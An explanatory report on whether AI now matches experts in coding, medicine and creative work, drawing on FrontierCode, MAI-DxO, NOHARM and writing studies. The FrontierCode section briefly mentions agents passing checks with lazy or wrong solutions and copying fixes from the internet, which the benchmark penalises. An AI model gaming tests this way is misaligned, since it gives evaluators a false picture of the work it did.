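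- **The agent's own tests on the unfixed code.** A contributor who fixes a bug should normally add a test that would catch it if it came back. The grader runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that passes both before and after the fix can't detect the bug.
- **Adaptable tests.** A language model adjusts the names and similar details in the maintainer's tests to suit the agent's solution. This should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

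The task writers also tested their grading by writing lazy or wrong solutions to see if any passed, and unusual but valid ones to see if any failed. According to Cognition's own analysis, FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

One published task shows how demanding the result is. A program written in the language C++ printed warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wanted all of them to go through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which would add the prefix "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines. For those, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code of this form:

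```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The maintainer required this form instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` is the standard error channel and `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to it too. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the maintainer's version will send the whole message there, while the AI's version will send only the first line and still print the second on the screen. The task was meant to let developers control warnings from a single place. The AI's code partly defeats that purpose, and no test of the program's current behavior would reveal the fault.

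This criterion is a blocker, so the solution scores zero. That score is fair if the question is whether the maintainer would merge the change as it stands, but harsh as a measure of how useful the work is. The maintainer would probably write one comment and receive a corrected version minutes later. FrontierCode does not allow for such a revision, a limitation it shares with METR's study.

### Scores from June to November 2026

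The first version had 150 tasks. Cognition published results for the full set, the 100 hardest tasks (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond). Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets. On Diamond it scored 13.4%, about twice GPT-5.5's 6.3%. Cognition runs each model five times at every setting for how long it reasons, and reports the average at the best setting.

The next version gives zero to any run that makes unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. This matters because the real fix to an open-source problem is often online, where an agent could copy it. Version 2.0 followed in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and includes security fixes and work to speed programs up. Its model solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on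 thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should find and fix both.

| Published | Version and tasks | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.0, 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, all 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| October 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
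| October 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and was the best in the company's comparison. It can't be compared directly with June's 13.4% or with the 51.8%, because the tasks and the standard both changed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. AI probably improved a lot between June and November, since a newer model scored 45.5% on a test that Cognition had made harder, but these figures don't measure how much.

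Because scores can't exceed pass rates, Claude Fable 5.2 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts. FrontierCode has no human score, because nobody gave experienced contributors the same short requests and graded their first drafts. The model's shortfall from 100% therefore can't be read as the specialists' lead. People would not score 100% either, and a score well below that would be no surprise. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project had merged, and Cognition reports that its checks frequently found subtle faults in the original. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that had already been through review.

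Cognition also has a commercial stake in the results, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models. It has ties to Anthropic, whose models lead the table. In Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's creators, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. FrontierCode's tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Still, there is little sign that Cognition biased the test towards itself. SWE-2, which its name suggests is a successor to the company's SWE-1.6, dropped from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, one of the largest falls in the table.

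The best models also fall well short of full marks on sudo L7, a coding benchmark from another company, Surge AI. Its 60 tasks put agents in unfamiliar systems, where they have to choose a design, spot hidden risks and recognise when correct code still shouldn't ship. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 45.6%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 31.1%. These percentages aren't on the same scale as FrontierCode's, but both benchmarks grade more than whether the code runs.

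### AI code in live projects

Developers nevertheless accept a lot of AI code in their daily work. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", October 2026). That figure measures something different from the benchmark on which the company's best public model scores 49.1%.

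An AI's share of merged code measures how much of the accepted code it wrote, but not how much of its work was thrown away or how much of an expert's time went into choosing the tasks, explaining them and correcting the results. Suppose an engineer asks Claude for 100 changes, merges 50 immediately, and sends the other 50 back with comments until they are good enough to merge. Claude has written all the merged code, even though the engineer refused half of its first drafts. If the engineer had given up on 20 of the changes, Claude would still have written all the merged code.

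Anthropic's engineers also work in conditions much more favorable to AI than METR's maintainers did. They know their own code, can answer a model's questions, can keep awkward jobs for themselves, and use newer models. According to the filing, they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, so specialists still decide what goes in. The filing also puts the daily code contributed per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so either people now review much of it more lightly or AI does part of the reviewing. Volume is also a poor measure of useful work, because it rises when code is long-winded, one of the faults METR's maintainers objected to.

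Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well Anthropic's AI-written code holds up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it. People can therefore agree that AI writes a large share of the code and still hold quite different views of how much it contributes.

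Companies that use or sell coding agents report both successes and persistent problems. Anthropic says its newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Migrations, which move a program to a new language or system, probably suit AI better than most work because the old program shows what the new one should do. Customers of Cognition's coding agent, Devin, range from startups to Fortune 500 companies, and they also use it for migrations, as well as for bugs and features that their engineers never get round to. Yet Cognition writes that its experience of building and deploying Devin suggests the problem is "far from solved". Models still have trouble working out what a user intends, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in. Cognition's assessment deserves some weight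 because the company sells such an agent, although the same article promotes a benchmark designed to measure these weaknesses.

Neither Anthropic's 90% nor a FrontierCode score measures what happens to code after it is merged. To find out, a project would need to record how often AI-written changes later cause failures, open security holes or need rewriting, and compare them with specialists' changes of similar size and difficulty. It would have to keep this record for a long time, because a fault like the one in the `LOG_WARNING()` task does no harm until somebody changes the function, perhaps years later.

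Code that people wrote and approved can also contain unnoticed security holes. While Cognition was checking the tasks for version 2.0, one of its AI agents found a vulnerability in a solution that a project had already merged. Human reviewers examined the finding, and Cognition reported it to the project's maintainers.

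## Is AI more accurate and safer than doctors?

Doctors make mistakes that nobody notices, so a fair test of medical AI has to count the doctors' errors as well as the AI's. In several recent tests, AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than generalist doctors and wrote better treatment plans. These tests are much weaker evidence that AI is better than specialists, because specialists seldom took part. They are also much weaker evidence about live care, because most used written cases instead of patients.

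### Diagnosis

Many earlier tests of medical AI used multiple-choice questions or gave the model a complete description of the patient. In practice, a patient arrives with a complaint, and the doctor decides what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, says in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

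King's team published a test of this whole process in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its hardest cases are 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a short account of the case, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when explicitly asked for it. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up the cost of the visits and tests, since a system could otherwise improve its accuracy by ordering every test available.

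Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five doctors, whose roles the Chinese outlet 字母榜 describes in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as findings come in. The second chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that help tell the diseases apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis by pointing out findings that don't fit it. The fourth looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information and can veto expensive ones of little value. The fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

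In one case, a patient had months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve diseases, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C blood test, which confirmed scurvy.

The example shows what the panel is for, but the researchers chose it, and the panel may contribute less to the system's performance than the example suggests. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, attributes most of that performance to the underlying models.

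Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the main results. The score for doctors working without reference materials comes from a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

| Cases | Doctors' resources | Doctors correct | MAI-DxO correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | No reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 304 very hard published cases | Textbooks and the internet | 36% | 83% |
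| More typical emergency cases | Not in the report | 47% | 80% |

In the first version of the study, in 2025, MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, while 21 generalists working without references or colleagues scored 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) called these conditions artificial and the group too small for broad conclusions. The new study partly addresses this criticism by including doctors who could use references. They scored 14 percentage points higher than doctors without references, which closes less than a quarter of the 61-point gap.

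Colleagues could matter more than books. The new study's doctors were also generalists again, internists (doctors of general adult medicine) or general practitioners. 박 reports that the technology site TechCrunch raised this objection. MAI-DxO's 83% is therefore good evidence that it could help a generalist stuck on a strange case, but it doesn't show that it would beat the specialist who would normally take over.

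This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which came from a large database of hospital admissions. The emergency cases are also more typical. Every published puzzle has an interesting answer, so a system that suspects rare diseases too readily could do well on the puzzles and badly in an ordinary clinic. MAI-DxO scored only three points lower on the emergency cases, which suggests that it wasn't simply guessing rare diseases.

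The doctors' score of 47% on those cases probably understates what they can do in a hospital. They couldn't see how ill a patient looked, press on a painful abdomen or notice that an answer seemed untrue. The simulation supplies such findings as written notes of what someone else observed, which suits a language model better than a doctor. But it does require choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order, and the researchers found that MAI-DxO's investigations also cost less than the doctors'.

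Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. M3 Global Research reports that the model was o1-preview and that there were 76 patients. Early in the visit, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians, according to Human Progress.

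The physicians were two internists, so the comparison again left out emergency doctors, who specialize in this kind of work. The sample was also small. Among 76 patients, a lead of 12 to 17 percentage points is about 9 to 13 people. Still, the test used real records, which contain gaps and irrelevant details that published cases leave out. o1-preview also dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

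A model can give the correct final diagnosis despite poor reasoning. Doctors work from a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and choose tests to narrow it down. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at producing the differential. This matters most early in a case, when leaving a dangerous condition off the list may mean nobody tests for it. The study didn't include doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they would have produced better lists.

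Trials with patients have begun. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested such a system in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies mainly establish whether a procedure is workable, and they are seldom large enough to compare rates of rare harm. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess, will test how well MAI-DxO can sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency.

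### Treatment advice

Even after a correct diagnosis, a doctor has to choose treatments, order follow-up tests and warn the patient about danger signs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on this kind of advice, using cases from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The number of models and the results differ between versions of the paper. The latest, from mid-2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools in its main analysis.

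NOHARM has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and dermatology. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the risk of another reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as stronger, with no errors.

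To grade such answers, the researchers first listed things a doctor might do in each case, whether reasonable or not. Eight language models proposed 17,278 options, and physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest, leaving 4,249. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each option from 1 to 9 on whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm, giving 12,747 ratings in total.

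| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | Neither | None assigned |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

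An error of omission is failing to recommend an appropriate option, and an error of commission is recommending an inappropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the option the extreme rating. Their ratings agreed closely, falling within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options.

Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These can be harder to catch than a dangerous recommendation because an incomplete plan can look complete, so a doctor who relies on the AI to remember a crucial test may never notice that it is missing.

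Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, so even imperfect advice could be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. But doing nothing is a very low standard for a patient who can see a competent doctor this week.

These percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the AI's plan exactly and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured. In practice, a doctor would often fill the gaps. The automatic grader, a language model, was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. However, all three physicians had to agree on severity, which makes it less likely that the severe omissions were trivial.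 The grader also agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

The four clinical tools, which search medical articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest error rates and did better than the leading general models. All the systems did worse when physicians changed case details that shouldn't have affected the advice, such as an unrelated item in the patient's medical history. The researchers also tested several products by hand, as a doctor would use them, and got lower scores than with automated access wherever they could compare the two. A high benchmark score may therefore overstate the quality of advice a doctor gets from the same product, although the products may have changed between the tests.

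Having one model review another's advice sometimes reduced the potential for harm, if the final reviewer was strong. Teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors all come from one model, so they may share some mistakes that a panel of different models would catch.

### Generalist doctors with and without AI

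Wu and colleagues compared AI with 101 practising American physicians: 46 in internal medicine, 32 in family medicine, 21 in emergency medicine and two in general practice. All had finished their training, and 47 had practised for more than ten years. The cases were questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, so generalists are a fair baseline for the advice a patient might get before a specialist is available.

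Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases. For two, they could use the internet and medical references but no AI. For another two, they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI. The researchers varied the order of these conditions so that practice or tiredness would not favour one of them. This was a randomised study of written plans, and no patient received the treatments.

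The main score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Both give more weight to more serious matters, in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24 for mild, moderate and severe. The combined score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case has six appropriate actions: one whose omission could cause severe harm (weight 24), one moderate harm (weight 8) and four mild harm (weight 1 each). The weights add up to 36. A plan that includes the five less important actions but omits the most important one has a recall of 12/36, or 0.33. If all its recommendations are appropriate, its precision is 1 and its F1 score is 0.5. A plan with only the two most important actions has a recall of 32/36, or 0.89, and an F1 score of 0.94.

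Experienced generalist physicians wrote higher-scoring plans in both conditions that allowed AI than in the condition without it. Even with AI, though, they scored below many AI systems working alone.

Some of that lead may come from the format. The score rewards completeness, and a model can write a thorough plan in seconds, while a volunteer typing out six cases has reason to be brief. Both sides got nearly the same instructions to be complete, but some physicians may still have left out advice they would automatically give a patient. Language models also proposed the options in the rubric, so it may cover the actions models tend to suggest more fully than those doctors would think of. The result still matters because omitted tests and missed follow-up also harm patients in practice, but the size of the lead is less certain than its direction.

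Some physicians with access to the AI never tried it, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, including the bad ones, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. The physicians must therefore have contributed something that the AI had missed.

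The calculation doesn't show that doctors should copy all of an AI's advice. Doctors on a busy ward can overlook an AI's mistakes when they review its advice, and a longer list of tests and treatments costs money and takes time, which NOHARM doesn't measure. The cases also came from puzzling but mostly non-urgent outpatient consultations, so the results may not hold for hospital patients or for simple visits to a family doctor.

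### Patients who ask a chatbot directly

Error rates from NOHARM can't be applied to patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home, because its questions came from primary care doctors writing to specialists. Those doctors know which symptoms, drugs and test results are relevant. A patient may leave out a fact that changes the answer, and may not recognise a bad answer.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Even 5% is high for advice that many people will follow without checking. The paper gives no matching figure for doctors, who also answer patients' messages in a hurry and sometimes wrongly, so the evaluation does not show that chatbots are less safe than doctors. The paper also cites research showing that standard tests contain too few of the kinds of questions patients ask.

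Physicians can't read millions of such answers, so automatic grading is attractive. But *No-Harm-Jury* also cites work by Nasser, who found that language models acting as judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). NOHARM's automatic grader did much better, probably because specialists had already decided which actions were harmful and the grader only had to match the answer to their list. *No-Harm-Jury* instead uses a panel of different models to score answers to 3,000 questions. A panel can offset the individual errors of its models, but it can't correct mistakes they all make.

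### Paperwork

In a study of 1,294 discharge summaries from five London hospitals, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, drafts from a small language model were judged safer than doctors' notes. A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary for the family doctor when a patient leaves, covering the diagnosis, treatment, changes to medicines and next steps. An omission can do harm weeks later, for example if the family doctor continues a drug that the hospital had stopped.

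The baseline in this study is very different from the one in NOHARM. Junior doctors usually write the discharge summaries in British hospitals, in between other duties, so the study is better evidence of how the AI drafts compare with ordinary summaries than with the best an experienced consultant could write. For a hospital deciding whether to use the drafts, ordinary summaries are the right comparison because they are what its patients get now.

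The task also suits a language model. Most of the facts are already in the patient's record, so the model has to select and arrange them rather than diagnose the patient. Its main disadvantage is that it has no access to information nobody wrote down. A doctor may remember telling the family about a worrying scan, but if that conversation is not in the record, it won't be in the draft. Someone who knows the patient therefore still has a reason to read the draft before it goes out.

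### Why specialists are still largely untested

All these comparisons used generalists, junior doctors or no doctors at all. Most of the studies on the *Nature Medicine* list had the same limitation.

Specialists wrote NOHARM's answer key but did not take the test. Because their ratings define the correct answers, an AI that recommended a treatment that was better than the panel realised would lose points or gain nothing. NOHARM can therefore show that an AI falls short of the panel's combined judgement, but not that it has surpassed it.

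An individual specialist would probably fall short of the panel too. When specialists reviewed the original consultations, they made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. The gap between the AI's score and a perfect one therefore doesn't measure how far the AI trails a cardiologist on a question about the heart.

A fairer test would have specialists answer new consultations in their own field. A separate panel could then rate their plans and the AI's without knowing which was which, and give credit for good ideas that weren't on any list made beforehand. To compare safety in practice, researchers would also have to follow enough patients to detect rare but serious harm.

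## Can AI match skilled writers, designers and musicians?

Quality in creative work is partly a matter of taste, so the result of a comparison depends on whether the judges are experts or members of the public. It also depends on whether they know who made each piece. In blind tests of short passages, the public tends to like AI writing at least as much as human writing. Trained writers strongly preferred human work until researchers trained a model on the books of the author it was imitating.

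### Judges who know the source

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how author labels affect judgments of writing. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident in many styles. They showed 556 people passages by Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with no author named, with the right author, or with the wrong one. Both the readers and the 13 AI models used as judges favoured passages labelled as human-written.

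PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower if they believed a machine had written them. The effect held for poetry and prose, for different emotional tones, and for stories about people, aliens and robots.

People who rate AI writing lower may still be as willing to read and pay for it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), an experiment with 654 people, found that labeling a short story as AI-written lowered readers' opinion of it but not the time they spent reading it, or the money and work they would give to finish it. The experiment used only one story, but its result is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they dislike AI writing.

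Readers often like AI fiction when they aren't told who or what wrote it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people rate short stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The readers liked the AI stories more, particularly when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. Blind tests measure skill better, but labelled tests are closer to how people choose books in a shop, where they can see the author's name.

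Using AI models as judges is cheaper but doesn't solve the problem. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated unlabelled human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity and found little difference, except that the AI stories scored higher on authenticity and elaboration. An AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that some AI judges, when given scrambled text and asked which story was more creative, kept choosing the same position on the page.

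### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most detailed comparison with skilled writers. Its 28 writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. Several have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers. They imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They were paid $75 an excerpt and had no deadline.

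Each brief contained 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of their style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same briefs as the writers. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged unlabelled pairs of human and AI excerpts, though the writers never judged their own. In some comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt. In others they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

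The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised collection of text. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. The model then learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The researchers excluded the test passages from this training.

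The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which look larger than the preferences behind them. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds in its favour are p/(1 − p), and the odds in favour of the human excerpt are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the AI's odds by the human's:

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI 74% of the time, not the 89% that odds of 8.16 to 1 would suggest. The table below uses the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned model and percentages calculated with the formula for the prompted models.

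| Judges and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, better written | 27% (OR 0.13) | 58% (OR 1.87) |
| MFA-trained readers, closer in style | 29% (OR 0.16) | 74% (OR 8.16) |
| General readers, better written | 57% (OR 1.82) | 70% (OR 5.42) |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% (OR 1.06) | 80% (OR 16.65) |

The trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned model's writing is fairly small, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. Their preference for its imitation of style is much clearer. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up on the same experiment, gives different figures for the experts. They preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. Since 82.7% is 124 of the 150 pairs, these figures probably count which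 excerpt won each pair, while the table counts individual votes.

Trained writers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. When they compared writing by people and by prompted models, trained writers scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers scored 0.08, so the public's 57% averages many conflicting tastes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly explained their choices by mentioning flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

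Prompted models write smooth, clear prose, which may explain why they did better with the public. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a similar result for poetry, in which non-expert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, above poems by canonical poets on several measures.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that made the text recognisable as AI writing. The detection program Pangram classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers liked prompted excerpts less the more recognisable they were. The number of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so most of the readers' objection must have had other causes.

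The experiment is strong evidence that AI can imitate a known author's voice over a page, and the AI won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. But the task suited the fine-tuned model, which had been trained on the author's complete works, while the writers' brief supplied 20 samples. The brief also told both sides what to write about, so neither had to think of a story. Imitation is a ghostwriter's specialism, while most novelists spend years developing their own voice. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one excerpt. These models date from 2024, though, and newer ones may need less training to do as well.

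A *New York Times* quiz compared passages by famous authors with versions written by Claude Opus 4.5. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. Readers split evenly over an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. The quiz had only five pairs of passages, though, and *Problems with AI prose*, an essay about the quiz, explains that the model was given each author's passage before writing its own version. The model could therefore borrow the content and structure of each scene.

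### Longer work

All these tests use short passages. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and design, points out that the quiz's excerpts didn't require sustained coherence and suggests that longer ones would probably favour human writers. A novelist has to remember what each character knows, prepare an ending hundreds of pages in advance and keep the voice consistent. *The AI Fiction Paradox* still describes long fiction as difficult for AI.

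Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because the models of the time could not write long narratives unaided. They estimate that 100,000 words of raw text from a fine-tuned model cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for a novel by one of their writers. But the $81 covers only computing. Someone would still have to plan the book, join the excerpts and edit the result, which could be most of the work of producing a good novel.

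*Fabula* (2026), a project to build a storytelling tool with writers, lists earlier complaints from professional writers that AI stories are repetitive and clichéd, lack subtext, and have predictable, moralistic endings. Some of these faults concern the whole story, so readers could easily miss them in a 450-word excerpt. *Fabula* also notes that newer models seem to be improving.

Readers may still tolerate such faults in popular fiction. In *The Spectator*, Lionel Shriver describes how Hachette bought *Shy Girl*, a self-published horror novel, and released it in Britain. Readers complained that the prose looked like AI's, and Pangram assessed 78% of the text as AI-generated. Hachette decided to discontinue the book and cancelled the American edition. Yet readers on the review site Goodreads gave it an average of 3.5 stars. The author blames an editor for the AI text, and outsiders don't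 know how much a person revised it, so the novel can't show what a model would write alone. But the case suggests that a publisher may reject a book for containing AI text even when many readers enjoyed it.

Translation is a more exact kind of literary work because the translator has to preserve the original's meaning as well as its style. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers still prefer human translations.

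### Does AI keep producing the same thing?

A model that writes one good story may not be able to write ten different ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that individual language models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In one example, 25 models each answered the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times, and the answers fell into two main clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. It examined 750 answers from 15 models on each of 12 topics and found more than two clusters every time. It also argues that a similarity score means little without a baseline, because answers to the same prompt will resemble each other whoever writes them. If 750 people were asked for a metaphor about time, many would probably also compare it to a river or a thief.

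Other research compares AI with human writers, and it supports a weaker version of the claim. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a study in the journal *PNAS* in which AI stories repeated plot elements from one attempt to the next, while human plots rarely recurred. It also cites work in which models wrote less varied text than people did, and larger models were sometimes less varied than smaller ones. The original example probably exaggerated how similar AI stories are, but AI's range does appear narrower than that of a group of human writers.

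One likely cause is post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to give answers people approve of. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) summarises the theory that this training favours familiar responses and removes the unusual ones, which would contain most new ideas. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable.

*IDEAFix* (2026), a study of creative prompting, found that more specific briefs and different prompting methods made individual ideas more unusual. But taken together, the models' ideas remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Better prompts may therefore satisfy someone who needs one idea, but a company that asks for fifty may still get many similar proposals for apps.

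A blind test of single excerpts can't detect repetition across a model's work, because no judge reads enough of it to grow tired of it. A magazine editor might be satisfied with one AI story, then notice by the sixth that they all end with a small reconciliation in a kitchen. Fine-tuning might help, since a model trained on Rushdie should write differently from one trained on Atwood, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test whether either model's twentieth excerpt would be as fresh as its first.

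### Images, design and video

Image generators work well for stock content, where adequate quality is enough, because the user can make many pictures and choose one. A school that wants a picture of autumn leaves for its newsletter, for example, could use any of thousands of photographs. It can generate twenty pictures and pick the nicest.

Commissioned work has to meet the client's brief. A brewery might order a label with its logo, an exact shade of green, a legal notice in a minimum type size and space for a barcode. If one letter of the brewery's name is wrong, the brewery can't use the label until somebody fixes it, however striking the picture is.

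Corrections are often easier to make in a designer's file than in an AI-generated image. Designers usually keep the text, logo and background on separate layers, so they can move the logo without changing anything else. A basic image generator produces a flat image with no layers. To move the logo, someone has to cut it out and repaint the area behind it, or generate a new version, which may change parts the client had already approved.

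In video, an actor, jacket or room must also look the same from one shot to the next. If a tool generates each shot separately, it can give the jacket different buttons, and an editor has to repair or remake the shot. A single attractive clip is therefore weak evidence that a tool can produce a whole advertisement. Agents in the Remote Labor Index made similar mistakes. Agents have since scored higher overall, but the overall scores don't show how much they have improved at design or video.

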